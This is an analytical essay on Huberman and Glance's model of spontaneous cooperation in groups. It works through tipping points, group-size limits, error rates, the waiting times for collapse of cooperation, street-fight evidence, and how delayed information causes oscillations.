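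### Where the curves cross

The level of cooperation stays the same on average when ρ(f) = f. These fixed points are where the graph of ρ(f) crosses the diagonal line y = f. Where ρ(f) is above the diagonal, more agents would choose to cooperate than do now, so f rises, and where it is below, f falls.

For bandwagon agents in the group of 12, there are three crossings, at nearly 0, at 0.75 and at nearly 1. A group that starts at 0.7 drifts down to universal defection, and one that starts at 0.8 drifts up to almost universal cooperation. The crossing at 0.75 is therefore an unstable fixed point, a tipping point between the two stable ones.

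A small disturbance at a fixed point grows or shrinks at the rate α(slope − 1), where the slope is that of ρ(f) at that point, so the fixed point is stable if the slope is below 1 and unstable if it is above. At the tipping point the slope is about 3.7, so disturbances grow quickly. At the two end points ρ(f) is almost flat, so disturbances shrink at a rate close to α, and the group recovers in about the time its members take to reconsider once.

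Without errors, the tipping point would be at the threshold itself, 0.67. Errors raise it to 0.75 because they make a mostly cooperative group look less cooperative than it is. This group therefore needs about one more cooperator to tip towards cooperation.

Opportunistic agents settle differently. In the group of ten with H = 10 and no errors, ρ(f) is 0 for f below 0.146, 1 between 0.146 and 0.854, and 0 above 0.854. It crosses the diagonal at 0, which is stable, at 0.146, which is the tipping point, and at 0.854. Between 0.146 and 0.854 everyone who reconsiders cooperates, and above 0.854 everyone who reconsiders defects. The group therefore returns to 0.854 from both sides, which makes this fixed point stable as long as information is current.

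With p = 0.95, the probability of falling between the two levels equals f when f is about 0.82, or about eight agents out of ten. Huberman and Glance simulated this group and found that the number of cooperators fluctuated around eight, usually by one and occasionally by two. At any time, some agents are free riding, but because the agents are identical, they take turns.

### Critical group sizes

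The threshold E_crit = (nc − b)/(Hα(b − c)) rises with group size n, which moves the tipping point up until the group no longer has a stable cooperative state. Huberman and Glance calculate the group sizes at which the set of stable states changes for H = 50, b = 2.5, c = 1 and α = 1, which give a threshold of (n − 2.5)/75. The derivations assume that errors are rare enough not to shift the curves.

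Cooperation becomes impossible when the threshold exceeds 1, the highest value E(f) can take. Setting E_crit = 1 and solving for n gives

n* = Hα(b/c − 1) + b/c,

which is 77.5. In a group of 78 or more, no agent would cooperate even if it saw everyone else doing so. The limit is the same for opportunistic agents, because 4f(1 − f) also peaks at 1.

There is also a group size below which cooperation is the only outcome. Huberman and Glance give a formula for this size without the reasoning, but one can recover the reasoning by asking when a single contribution is enough to win over everybody else. One contributor makes the perceived fraction 1/n, so for bandwagon agents the condition is 1/n > E_crit. With the values above, this becomes n² − 2.5n − 75 < 0, which holds for n below 10. An opportunistic agent thinks it has about four times as much influence when cooperation is rare, so its condition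 is roughly 4/n > E_crit, which holds up to n = 18.

This lower limit depends on somebody making the first contribution. If nobody contributes, every agent perceives f = 0, believes it has no influence and defects. An accidental contribution starts the process, but this kind of error is less plausible than a failed attempt to contribute. A lorry can easily miss a full recycling bin, but few households recycle without meaning to. Huberman and Glance give defectors a separate accuracy, q, but set it equal to p for most of their analysis. If q were 1, defectors would never contribute by mistake, and a group in universal defection would stay there for ever, whatever its size.

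A group of between 10 and 77 bandwagon agents has two stable states, and errors can eventually carry it from one to the other. Huberman and Glance find the long-run state by comparing the areas between ρ(f) and the diagonal on either side of the threshold, E_crit. From 0 to the threshold, the diagonal lies above ρ(f), and the area between them, E_crit²/2, measures how strongly the group is held in defection. From the threshold to 1, ρ(f) lies above the diagonal, and the area between them, (1 − E_crit)²/2, measures how strongly the group is held in cooperation. The two areas are equal when the threshold is one half, which happens at n = 40. The long-run state is cooperation below n = 40 and defection above it.

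| Group size | Stable states for bandwagon agents | Long-run state |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| 10 to 39 | Cooperation and defection | Cooperation |
| 40 | Cooperation and defection | Neither is favoured |
| 41 to 77 | Cooperation and defection | Defection |
| 78 and above | Defection | Defection |

A group of 30 that starts in defection is in a metastable state, and so is a group of 60 that starts in cooperation. With H = 9.5, the corresponding sizes are about 5, 9.6 and 16.8. Cooperation can therefore last in the group of 12 but is not its long-run state, while it is the long-run state in a group of six.

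Doubling the horizon H from 50 to 100 raises the upper limit on group size from 77 to 152 and the switching point from 40 to 77, but it raises the lower limit only from 10 to 13, because the lower limit grows with the square root of H. A longer horizon therefore greatly extends the range of group sizes in which cooperation can survive, but does little to help a single contributor start it.

The figure of 40 applies only to bandwagon agents. For opportunistic agents with E(f) = 4f(1 − f), the same comparison of areas gives a switch at about 75, so partial cooperation is the long-run state at almost every group size where it is possible. The level of cooperation falls as the group grows, from about 94 per cent in a group of 20 to 85 per cent at 40, 74 per cent at 60 and 54 per cent at 77, after which it drops to zero. Bandwagon agents without errors go from full cooperation at 77 to none at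 78.

### How more error blurs the boundaries

In a group of 70, the threshold is 0.9. If p is also 0.9 and everyone intends to cooperate, the mean perceived fraction is 0.9, so about half of those who reconsider will decide that too few are cooperating. Cooperation then breaks down, although the group could have sustained it with perfect information. The reverse happens in a group of ten, where the threshold is 0.1. If nobody intends to cooperate, accidental contributions raise the mean perceived fraction to 0.1, so about half of those who reconsider will decide to cooperate.

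Errors therefore remove the metastable states from both ends of the range of group sizes. Solving the equation for the crossings with p = 0.9 now gives two stable states only in groups of roughly 21 to 62 members. The switching point stays at 40 because, at a threshold of one half, errors affect cooperators and defectors equally, provided both are given the same accuracy.

With still more error, the two remaining boundaries meet. Huberman and Glance find that at p = 0.59, groups of every size have a single fixed point. (They write that this happens when p is greater than 0.59, but more error means a lower p.) Groups smaller than 40 then settle at a level that is more cooperative than not, larger groups settle at a less cooperative level, and the change between them is gradual.

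Since f counts intentions, a high value need not mean that the agents are producing the common good. At p = 0.5 and n = 20, the equation gives about 99 per cent of agents intending to cooperate, but half of their attempts fail. They all pay the cost of 1, and each receives 1.25 on average, the same amount as if they had all intended to defect.

The opportunistic group of ten shows the same blurring at a milder level of error. Universal defection is stable there without errors, but not when p = 0.95. Even if nobody intends to cooperate, there is about a 9 per cent chance that two or more members contribute by accident, which is enough to make an observer join. Once one agent intends to cooperate, the chance of two or more contributions rises to about 35 per cent.

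### Whether large groups fail

Huberman and Glance's upper limit agrees with the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. Many sociologists accepted this argument, although large groups such as women or Black Americans had produced much bigger movements than small groups had. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, reply that the effect of group size depends on how the cost of providing a good changes as more people share it. A good has jointness of supply to the extent that its cost stays the same however many people enjoy it. Bridges and tax loopholes both have high jointness of supply. Lobbying for a loophole, for example, costs the same whether one company benefits or a thousand do.

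They illustrate the two extremes with computers. Suppose a department's terminals must stand in a public room and half its members want to work at any one time. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. A professor who buys a terminal for $500 raises her own chance of finding one free by 0.1 in the small department and by 0.01 in the large one. The purchase is worthwhile only if she values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one, so in this case Olson is right that members of larger groups have less reason to contribute.

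Suppose somebody has to pay a fixed fee to connect the whole site to BITNET, an early network between universities. Suppose also that one user in 100 has enough interest and grant money to pay it alone, and that other users' free riding makes no difference to that person. About 10 per cent of sites with ten users will then have a connection, about 60 per cent of sites with 100, and practically all sites with 1,000.

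Huberman and Glance cite this result in *Diversity and Collective Action* when they restrict their model to divisible goods. Their own formula also favours larger groups if b grows in proportion to the group, as the case of a fixed return of 0.25 per member showed. If that return is v, the total benefit b is vn, and the threshold becomes

E_crit = n(c − v)/(Hα(vn − c)).

In the original formula, the numerator grows with n and the denominator stays fixed, so the threshold rises without limit. Here both grow with n, and the threshold falls towards (c − v)/(Hαv), which removes the group-size limit of 77. With v = 0.25, c = 1, H = 50 and α = 1, the threshold is 0.30 in a group of five (the smallest that gains anything from cooperating), 0.10 in a group of ten, and close to 0.06 in a very large group.

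A large group can sustain cooperation more easily than a small one, but cooperation is harder to start. As the group grows, the threshold levels off at about 6 per cent of its members, while a lone contributor makes up an ever smaller share. Reaching the threshold takes seven cooperators in a group of 100 and 61 in a group of 1,000.

Oliver and Marwell offer an answer to the problem of starting, but it requires a second change to the assumptions. Huberman and Glance's basic agents are identical, and each would lose by contributing if nobody responded. In Oliver and Marwell's account, the user who pays for BITNET gains more from it than it costs, so that user faces no dilemma. Larger groups do better because they are more likely to contain such people. Oliver and Marwell calculate how many contributors it takes to buy a $125 software package when the average user will give $5. If all users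 are alike, it takes 25, whatever the size of the site. If contributions follow a moderately skewed distribution with the same average, it takes 15 people at a site with 100 users, nine at a site with 1,000 and seven at a site with 10,000.

A larger group can do worse even when one member's enjoyment of a good takes nothing from the others. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) study a good that every member enjoys in full if at least a certain number contribute. The members are identical and decide once, at the same time, whether to contribute. In the best equilibrium in which all contribute with the same probability, a larger group is less likely to obtain the good, and its members are worse off on average.

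In one of their examples, the good needs six contributors, and contributing costs a fifth of what the good is worth to a member. A contribution makes a difference only if exactly five others contribute, so contributing is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 0.2. In a group of 22 the chance can just reach 0.2, but in a group of 23 it cannot, and nobody contributes. When the cost is low enough, there is no such limit on group size, and the probability of success falls towards a positive level as the group grows.

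Most real goods lie between the extremes. In Huberman and Glance's formula, any dilution that continues as the group grows will eventually prevent cooperation, though perhaps only in groups so large that the limit hardly matters. If b is 2.5 in a group of ten and grows with the square root of n, the upper limit on group size rises from 77 to about 1,500. Oliver and Marwell would expect a large group to overcome the remaining dilution if its members differ enough.

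In a later review, *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, Oliver and Marwell (2001) explain that they disputed Olson's empirical claim that no contribution to a large group has a noticeable effect, but never his claim that rational people will not make contributions without one. In their view, whether a contribution has a noticeable effect depends on how contributions turn into units of the good, and there is no general rule about group size.

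Huberman and Glance advise organisations that want spontaneous cooperation to divide themselves into small units. Their formula supports this advice for a bonus pool, where each additional member takes a share, but contradicts it for a shared software library. If each contribution to the library is worth 0.25 to everyone who can use it, splitting 100 people into ten groups with separate libraries raises the threshold from 0.06 to 0.10 and cuts the total benefit of each contribution from 25 to 2.5.

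## Running the simulation to see how long cooperation or defection lasts

The equation for the average shows which levels of cooperation are stable, but not how long a group will stay in a metastable state. For example, cooperation is the long-run state for ten bandwagon agents with a horizon of 12, but the theory doesn't show how long they will take to reach it if they start out defecting. To measure such times, Huberman and Glance simulated the agents' decisions one by one.

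### One decision at a time

Each agent wakes independently of the others, at random moments with average rate α, and reconsiders whether to cooperate or defect. Waking all the agents at once would make a different model. A run goes as follows.

1. Set the starting choices, for example all 12 agents cooperating, and set the clock to zero.
2. Draw the time until the next agent wakes. This time follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(nα), which is a twelfth of a time unit for 12 agents with α = 1. Move the clock forward and pick the agent at random.
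3. Look up what every agent intended at a time τ earlier. If τ = 0, use the present intentions.
4. Add the errors. Reverse the effect of each agent's choice with probability 1 − p, count the contributions that result, and divide by n to get the perceived fraction.
5. Work out E at the perceived fraction and compare it with E_crit. The agent cooperates if E is higher, defects if it is lower, and tosses a coin if the two are equal.
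6. Record the time and the number of agents who now intend to cooperate. Return to step 2, and stop once the group has crossed over to its other stable state.

The modeller has to decide when to count a group as having switched between cooperation and defection. A group can reach its tipping point and then return to its earlier state, so it is safer to wait until nearly everyone has switched. Waiting adds little to the measured time because the switch itself is quick.

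Huberman and Glance report times in steps of average length 1/α, so each agent reconsiders about once per step. In a group of 12, a run of 4,000 steps contains about 48,000 decisions.

### Two cooperating groups merge

In the main experiment, two groups of six bandwagon agents, all cooperating, merge into one group of 12. The agents have a horizon of 9.5 and an accuracy of 0.93, with b = 2.5, c = 1 and α = 1 as before, and their information is one time unit old. Cooperation was the long-run state in each group of six, but it is only metastable in the merged group.

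In the run that Huberman and Glance show, the 12 agents go on cooperating for almost 4,000 time steps after the merger, then abruptly all defect. The payoffs, the agents' beliefs and the size of the group do not change just before the collapse. In *The outbreak of cooperation*, Glance and Huberman call such sudden switches, in either direction, "outbreaks".

Other runs with the same settings gave very different times. In *Diversity and Collective Action*, Huberman and Glance report an average of about 5,000 steps and a range from less than 1,000 to more than 10,000. Times would vary this much if the group had the same small chance of collapsing at every step. With a mean of 5,000, about 18 per cent of runs would then end within 1,000 steps and about 14 per cent would last beyond 10,000. A group that had cooperated for 4,000 steps would also be no closer to collapse than one that had just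 merged.

A single run therefore gives almost no information about the average. Even the mean of ten runs would typically be off by about 1,600 steps. Huberman and Glance averaged 600 runs at each value of p, which reduces the typical error to about 200 steps when the mean is 5,000. Some models also need many runs because the outcome itself varies. *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (2024) studies an evolutionary model in which chance can lead a population to either universal cooperation or universal defection under identical settings, and estimates the probability of cooperation from 10,000 runs.

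How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on p, the probability that others perceive an agent's action correctly. When Huberman and Glance lowered p from 0.93 to 0.91, cooperation typically collapsed after hundreds of steps instead of thousands. The average times to collapse fit an exponential curve whose exponent is a quadratic function of p. The caption to their graph of these averages mistakenly describes p as the probability that others misperceive the action, though elsewhere in the paper p is the accuracy.

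### A landscape with two valleys

To explain the long waits, Huberman and Glance use a function that Huberman had introduced with H. A. Ceccatto in 1989:

Ω(f) = ∫ [f′ − ρ(f′)] df′, from 0 to f.

The slope of Ω at any point is f − ρ(f), so the equation for the average becomes df/dt = −α × (slope of Ω). On average, the group moves downhill on the graph of Ω, and it moves faster where the graph is steeper. The stable states are at the bottoms of the valleys, and the tipping point is at the top of the barrier between them.

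The merged group has a threshold, E_crit, of two-thirds. Without errors, the height of the barrier on each side equals one of the two areas that Huberman and Glance compare to find the long-run state. The barrier to leaving defection is E_crit²/2, or 0.22, and the barrier to leaving cooperation is (1 − E_crit)²/2, or 0.06. In a group of six, where the threshold is about 0.25, these barriers are 0.03 for defection and 0.28 for cooperation. The merger therefore lowers the barrier to leaving cooperation from 0.28 to 0.06.

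Groups of opportunistic agents fluctuate more than groups of bandwagon agents because their cooperative valley has a rounded bottom short of full cooperation, so the number cooperating can rise or fall from there. A bandwagon group at full cooperation can only lose cooperators.

Without errors, a group would stay for ever in the valley where it started. With errors, agents sometimes misread the group and switch, and the group usually slides back when they reconsider. Occasionally enough of them switch at about the same time to carry the group over the barrier. Physicists have solved the same problem for a particle that random knocks eventually drive out of a hollow. Huberman and Glance take over their result, that the average crossover time is

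constant × exp(nh/σ),

where h is the height of the barrier on the side the group starts from and σ measures the uncertainty. By their calculation, lowering p from 0.93 to 0.91 reduces the barrier around cooperation by 21 per cent.

The wait grows exponentially with n because more errors must coincide in a larger group. When all 12 agents intend to cooperate, four contributions must fail before an agent with a threshold of two-thirds hesitates. In a group of 24 with the same threshold, eight must fail, and the chance that an agent who wakes will defect falls from 0.004 to 0.00009. *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (2017) reports a similar result for a quite different model, in which the whole population eventually dies out. The average time to extinction grows at least exponentially with the scale of the population.

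The comparison with 24 agents holds the threshold fixed by raising the horizon from 9.5 to 21.5. If the horizon stays at 9.5, adding members raises the threshold and makes cooperation less durable. In a group of 14, the threshold is 0.81, and an agent who wakes in a fully cooperating group defects with probability 0.07. At that rate of error, the cooperative valley has disappeared. So larger groups do not always cooperate for longer, even though the formula has n in the exponent.

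Once the group is over the barrier, nearly every agent who wakes makes the new choice, so the switch lasts only until everyone has woken. On average, the last of n agents wakes after (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/α. With α = 1, this is about 3.1 time units for 12 agents and 7.5 for 1,000, since the sum grows only with the logarithm of n. An observer would therefore see a long period of little change, followed by a sudden switch.

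### Counting the errors

One can check the main experiment by calculating the probability of errors directly. With H = 9.5, the threshold for 12 agents is exactly eight contributions. If everyone intends to cooperate, an agent that wakes after four failures cooperates or defects with equal probability, and it defects after five or more. Each contribution fails with probability 0.07, so the chance of exactly four failures is 0.00665 and the chance of five or more is 0.00088. The agent therefore defects with probability 0.00665/2 + 0.00088, or about 0.004.

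If everyone intends to defect, errors are just as common, but it takes eight of them to make the agent toss a coin and nine to make it cooperate. The probability that it cooperates is about one in nine million.

A single mistaken defection usually does no damage, because the agent goes back to cooperating when it next wakes. Until then, though, the other agents are more likely to defect too. The table gives the chance that a waking agent will defect, first from the exact count and then from the normal approximation used earlier to calculate ρ(f).

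| Intend to cooperate, out of 12 | Chance of defecting, exact | Chance of defecting, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 11 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.052 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

These chances also give the average wait, if one assumes for simplicity that information is up to date. At each level, "down" is the rate at which cooperators switch to defecting and "up" is the rate at which defectors switch to cooperating. The average time to lose one more cooperator is then

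1/down + (up/down) × (average time to lose one from the level above).

With 12 cooperating, the rate down is 12 × 0.0042 = 0.05, so the first loss takes about 20 time units. Going from 11 to 10 takes about 94, because the group often returns to 12 first. The next three losses take about 216, 208 and 69, and the rest together take less than 10, for a total of about 620 time units. At p = 0.91, the chance of defecting from full cooperation is about 0.010 instead of 0.004, and the total falls to about 94. A collapse takes several misreadings close together, so making each one two and a half times as likely shortens the wait by a much larger factor.

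The same calculation in the other direction gives an average recovery time from universal defection of about 5 × 10²⁷ time units. If the agents reconsidered once a second, this would be roughly ten billion times the age of the universe. Huberman and Glance say only that recovery takes many orders of magnitude longer than the collapse.

The difference arises because the threshold is four contributions away from full cooperation but eight away from full defection. Each additional error that has to coincide makes a misreading far less likely, and a group needs a longer series of misreadings to leave defection. For the same reason, splitting the failed group into its original halves would restore cooperation quickly. In a group of six where everyone defects, two accidental contributions are enough to make an agent cooperate, and this happens in about 6 per cent of readings. Each half would return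 to full cooperation after about seven time units on average.

The normal approximation is reliable near the tipping point but not when the whole group cooperates or defects. For a fully cooperating group, it puts the chance of defecting at 0.0002, about 24 times too low, because the number of failures has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. These underestimates compound, so the approximation gives cooperation a duration of about 88,000 time units instead of 620. For a fully defecting group, it underestimates the chance of mistaken cooperation by a factor of hundreds of millions. The approximation can therefore be used to find where a group might settle, but not how long it will stay there. The simulations avoid this problem because they draw each error individually.

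Ω has a similar weakness. It correctly identifies universal defection as the merged group's long-run state, but greatly understates how strongly the group favours it. According to Huberman and Glance, the probability of finding the group at f is proportional to exp(−nΩ(f)). This makes universal defection only about ten times as likely as full cooperation, although the two waiting times differ by a factor of about 10²⁵.

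The delay in information probably accounts for much of the remaining gap between 620 and the 5,000 steps in the experiment. An agent who wakes in the experiment responds to the group as it was one time unit earlier, before the latest defections. By the time others respond to a mistaken defection, the agent who made it has often gone back to cooperating, so mistakes are less likely to accumulate.

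The tie rule could matter even more. When cooperation is faltering, an agent often sees exactly eight contributors and tosses a coin. If it always cooperated instead, the average wait before cooperation collapses, with current information, would rise from 620 to about 95,000 time units. If it always defected, the wait would fall to about 105. Computers store two-thirds as a rounded value, and an error in the last digit can be enough to replace the coin toss with one of these fixed rules without the programmer noticing. Anyone repeating the experiment can avoid this by testing for a tie using whole numbers of contributors, or by choosing a horizon that keeps the threshold away from a whole number.

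### Sudden starts in street fights

The waits of thousands of steps exist only in simulations, but there is some evidence that real groups can start cooperating suddenly. *Spontaneous cooperation for public goods* (Bruggeman, Sprik and Quax, 2019) presents a model of unplanned protests, revolts and fights, and this model has a similar landscape. It adapts the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. In the adapted version, people in an uncertain situation tend to do what those around them are doing, and noise such as rumours or provocations makes some of them act differently by accident.

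Each person in the model has the value 1 when cooperating and −1/2 when defecting. The product of two people's values is positive if they act alike and negative if they don't. Dissatisfaction is minus the sum of these products for people who can see each other, weighted so that everyone gives the same total attention to others. In a pair, it is −0.25 per person if both defect, 0.5 if only one cooperates and −1 if both do. Both would be better off cooperating, but whoever goes first makes things worse until the other follows. When the noise reaches a critical level, a few accidental cooperators can set off a cascade. One example given is the street vendor in Tunisia who set off a revolution when he set himself on fire in December 2010.

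*Intergroup violence in bursts* (Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak, 2021) tested this model on 42 videos of street fights from sites such as YouTube and LiveLeak. Here the common good is victory over the other side, and cooperating means fighting. The researchers played each video many times at half speed, coded the behaviour of 406 people, and analysed 59 groups. All but one of these groups had fewer than ten members, and the average was 3.6. The researchers counted a group's start as a burst if at least half its members, or both members of a pair, were fighting within about two seconds of the first blow.

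The model predicts that a burst can happen only if at most a third of the group are unconditional defectors, people who will not or cannot fight whatever the others do. Of the 59 groups, 23 began fighting in a burst, 15 fought collectively but started more slowly, and 21 had at most one fighter. The average share of unconditional defectors was 0.19 in the groups with bursts and 0.49 in the others. By the researchers' count, the one-third limit misclassified 14 groups.

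This support is weaker than it seems, because the researchers classed anyone who did not fight while others did as an unconditional defector. In a group with only one fighter, everyone else therefore counts as an unconditional defector, and such a group by definition cannot have a burst. A fairer comparison leaves these groups out. In the data that Bruggeman and colleagues list for each group, the share of unconditional defectors averages about 0.29 in the 15 groups where collective violence started slowly, compared with 0.19 in those with bursts. In 11 of the 15 slow-starting groups, the share was a third or less, so the model would have predicted a burst.

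The researchers attribute these slow starts to local circumstances. In one case the fighters first had to get out of a car, and in another an opponent had fallen into bushes where only one person at a time could reach him. They suggest a limit of two seconds may be too strict. Their suggestion is reasonable, but loosening the limit after seeing the results makes the test less demanding.

The researchers also considered whether moving in step, which can make people feel united, explains the bursts. Some synchronised movement preceded 21 of the 23 bursts, but in 18 other cases no collective violence followed it. Provocation by the other side preceded 37 of the 38 outbreaks of collective violence. Because the researchers chose only videos that contained violence, they could not tell how often similar provocation does not lead to violence.

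In the study, fighting tended to start in small groups or small subgroups, and among the groups with bursts, larger ones had usually faced more provocation first (a correlation of 0.53). This fits one feature of Huberman and Glance's landscape, that a larger group needs more people to act out of turn before the rest join in.

But a sudden start is not evidence for beliefs about influence, because the people in Bruggeman and colleagues' model conform to those around them without forecasting how others will respond. The causes of the suddenness also differ. In the street fights, provocation builds up until the barrier to fighting disappears, whereas in the merged group the error rate stays constant and the collapse comes from an unlucky coincidence. The videos could not show a long wait for such a coincidence, since they average 101 seconds and mostly begin when a confrontation is already under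 way.

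## Adding delayed information

The merged group of 12 acted on information one time unit old, and this delay probably helped it keep cooperating. Among opportunistic agents, old information can make steady cooperation impossible.

Suppose nearly everyone in an opportunistic group has been cooperating. An agent who wakes sees this, thinks its own defection would hardly matter, and stops contributing. Agents who wake soon afterwards still see the old, high level, so they stop too, and cooperation keeps falling past the level at which they would all have been willing to contribute. Once agents see the fall, they start contributing again, but too many do so because for a while they still see the old, low level.

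The delay changes one term in the equation for the average. Agents who reconsider at time t respond to the level at t − τ:

df/dt = −α[f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))].

The first f has no delay because agents can only abandon the choices they are making now. The fixed points stay the same because old and current information are identical when f is constant. The delay affects only whether the group returns to a fixed point after a disturbance.

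A swing can be worked out by hand for the opportunistic group of ten with H = 10, α = 1, τ = 1 and no errors, whose members cooperate when they see a cooperating fraction between 0.146 and 0.854. Suppose the fraction is rising and passes 0.854. For one more time unit, agents who wake still see a lower level and cooperate, so the fraction climbs to 0.95. Then they see levels above 0.854 and defect. The fraction falls back below 0.854 almost at once, but agents keep defecting for another time unit, until it reaches 0.31. The climb back to 0.95 takes about 2.5 time units. Cooperation averages 70 per cent over the cycle, compared with a steady 85 per cent when information is current.

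With τ = 4, cooperation falls below 0.146 before anyone learns that it has started to fall. Agents who return to cooperation then sometimes see too few cooperators and defect again. If the group starts at full cooperation, the next four peaks are 0.83, 0.97, 0.91 and 0.87, with troughs of 0.08, 0.47 and 0.18 between them.

### How long a delay it takes

Let s be the slope of ρ at a fixed point, and u a small distance from it. Close to the fixed point the equation becomes

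du/dt = −αu(t) + αs·u(t − τ).

Trying u = exp(λt) gives λ = −α + αs·exp(−λτ). Disturbances die out if every solution λ has a negative real part. At the edge of stability λ = iω, which is an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. Separating the real and imaginary parts then gives

αs·cos(ωτ) = α and αs·sin(ωτ) = −ω.

Squaring and adding these gives α²s² = α² + ω², so ω = α√(s² − 1).

If s lies between −1 and 1, no such ω exists. The fixed point is stable without a delay, and no delay can bring it to the edge. In that range, when cooperation is 0.1 too high, agents who reconsider overcorrect by less than 0.1, so each swing is smaller than the last. If s is above 1, the fixed point is a tipping point with or without a delay. If s is below −1, the fixed point loses stability once τ exceeds

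arccos(1/s)/(α√(s² − 1)).

For s = −2 this is 2.09/(1.73α), or about 1.2/α. The swings that begin there last about 3.6/α each, three times the delay.

Bandwagon agents are more likely to cooperate the more cooperation they see, so for them s is never negative and delay cannot destabilise a stable state. Huberman and Glance attribute the absence of cycles to the linear form of the bandwagon condition, but any expectation function that keeps rising with f would have the same effect. For opportunistic agents, s is positive near universal defection, so that state stays stable. At the mixed level s is negative, because cooperation is already high enough that more of it makes agents less likely to cooperate.

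How steeply ρ falls at the mixed level depends on errors. In the group of ten with H = 10, that level lies between eight and nine cooperators, so we can estimate the slope from the chance that an agent cooperates when there are eight cooperators and when there are nine.

| Accuracy p | Chance of cooperating at eight | Chance at nine | Slope s | Critical delay (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 | −9.0 | 0.19 |
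| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.35 | −5.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.71 | −2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.83 | −1.0 | none |

Without errors, ρ is a step function, and any delay makes the group oscillate. With more errors, agents who wake at the same time get different readings and no longer all switch together. Diversity has a similar effect, because agents with different thresholds stop contributing at different levels of cooperation. Huberman and Glance claim that enough uncertainty or diversity will stabilise an opportunistic group whatever the delay, and the last row is consistent with this. However, stabilising the group through errors means losing many contributions, since at p = 0.78 more than a fifth of all attempts to contribute fail.

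Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, derives a similar limit for a population that an institution punishes based on old observations. In that model, only the delayed term remains near the equilibrium, so no range of slopes is safe, and a long enough delay always causes oscillation. Huberman and Glance's agents have a safe range because the term −αu(t) pulls the group back without delay.

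### Ten agents with old information

In Huberman and Glance's opportunistic group of ten, the number of cooperators stayed around eight with H = 10, p = 0.95 and no delay. In a second run, with p = 0.99 and τ = 1, it oscillated widely. In a third, with H = 5.5, p = 0.9 and τ = 4, the group alternated between long spells of near-universal defection and bursts of irregular fluctuation.

The first two runs differ in both accuracy and delay, so comparing them does not by itself show which difference caused the oscillations. The critical delays in the table suggest that the delay did. At τ = 1, the averaged equation would also oscillate with p = 0.95, and p would have to fall to about 0.86 for the oscillations to stop.

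In the third run the shorter horizon raises the threshold to 0.91, so agents cooperate only if they perceive four, five or six cooperators. The mixed level is then about 0.64, with a slope of about −3.7 and a critical delay of about 0.5. The delay of 4 is far longer than that, and the swings are wide enough to drop the group into defection. Errors then restart cooperation. When everyone intends to defect, an agent who wakes has a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing at least four accidental contributions. Three agents cooperating at once are enough to carry the group past its tipping point, which would take about 54 time units on average to happen with current information. The alternation therefore requires errors to start each burst of cooperation and a delay to end it.

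### Whether this is chaos

Huberman and Glance call the wandering chaotic. A deterministic process is chaotic if it stays within bounds without settling or repeating, and if tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially on average. The rate of that growth, called the largest Lyapunov exponent, is positive in a chaotic process. They report that the averaged equation produces chaos for some settings, and they raise the possibility of telling it apart from randomness. Their evidence for chaos among the ten agents is an irregular plot of the number cooperating over time, which one would also expect from noise.

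Noise can produce fairly regular cycles in a system that would otherwise settle down. Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics*, model people who harvest a renewable resource lightly or heavily and switch according to how much is left. They prove that the equations for an infinite population have no cycles, only swings that die out. With 200 harvesters the swings never die out, because random individual choices keep restarting them. Caruso and colleagues also fit the model to national records of fish landings, but that evidence is thin because in 162 of the series the strongest frequency was one cycle in about 63 years, the length of the record.

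Swings that depend on noise shrink as the group grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, while a true cycle keeps its size. Huberman and Glance report that larger groups follow the averaged equation more closely, so the oscillations in their second run are probably a true cycle. But changing the group size doesn't fully isolate the effect of noise, because agents in larger groups also read the level of cooperation more accurately, which makes ρ steeper and the group easier to destabilise. A better test would enlarge the group while holding the scatter of the readings fixed.

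To test the averaged equation for chaos, one would start two solutions from histories that differ by, say, one part in a million and measure how fast they separate. Two runs of the agent model separate anyway, because they draw different errors. One can remove this difference by giving both runs the same waking times and errors and changing only one agent's starting choice. But in a group of ten, one agent is already a tenth of the group, which leaves little room for a small difference to grow. Sooner or later, the shared errors will also lead the agents in both runs to make the same choices for longer than the delay, after which the runs stay identical. Ten noisy agents therefore cannot be chaotic in the strict sense. One could instead show that in groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 the early rate of separation approaches a positive exponent in the averaged equation. Until someone does this,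 the ten agents can fairly be called "bursty", but the claim of chaos applies only to the equation.

### When delay harms cooperation

Later work with quite different assumptions distinguishes opportunistic from bandwagon groups in much the same way. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, 2025) models payoffs that depend on how many people cooperated some time ago. If more cooperation makes defecting more tempting, the population can settle at a mixed level of cooperation, but a delay above a critical value (about 4.2 in the worked example) makes cooperation rise and fall in cycles instead. If more cooperation makes cooperating more rewarding, the population ends up at one extreme or the other, and delay adds no new behaviour.

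The effect of a delay also depends on how people use the information. Itkin simulated 240 agents who could profit from radical behaviour but risked punishment by an institution that was slow to notice it. When agents reacted only to the latest alarm level, every run was stable without a delay, but 96 per cent went into large swings with a delay of eight steps or more. Agents with a fixed policy never produced such swings. Agents who learned from past rewards and punishments fell in between, with large swings in 66 per cent of runs at a delay of 20 steps. Itkin takes this to mean that learning gives some protection, although only about 42 per cent of the learners' runs were stable even with no delay. Huberman and Glance's agents keep no memory and act on a single reading, so they belong with the reactive agents.

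The individuals also all receive their information equally late, which helps them overshoot together. *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability* studies games in which people do best by choosing differently from the majority, and lets the delay affect only some players at a time. A small probability of delay could stabilise the equilibrium in these games, but a large one could destabilise it.

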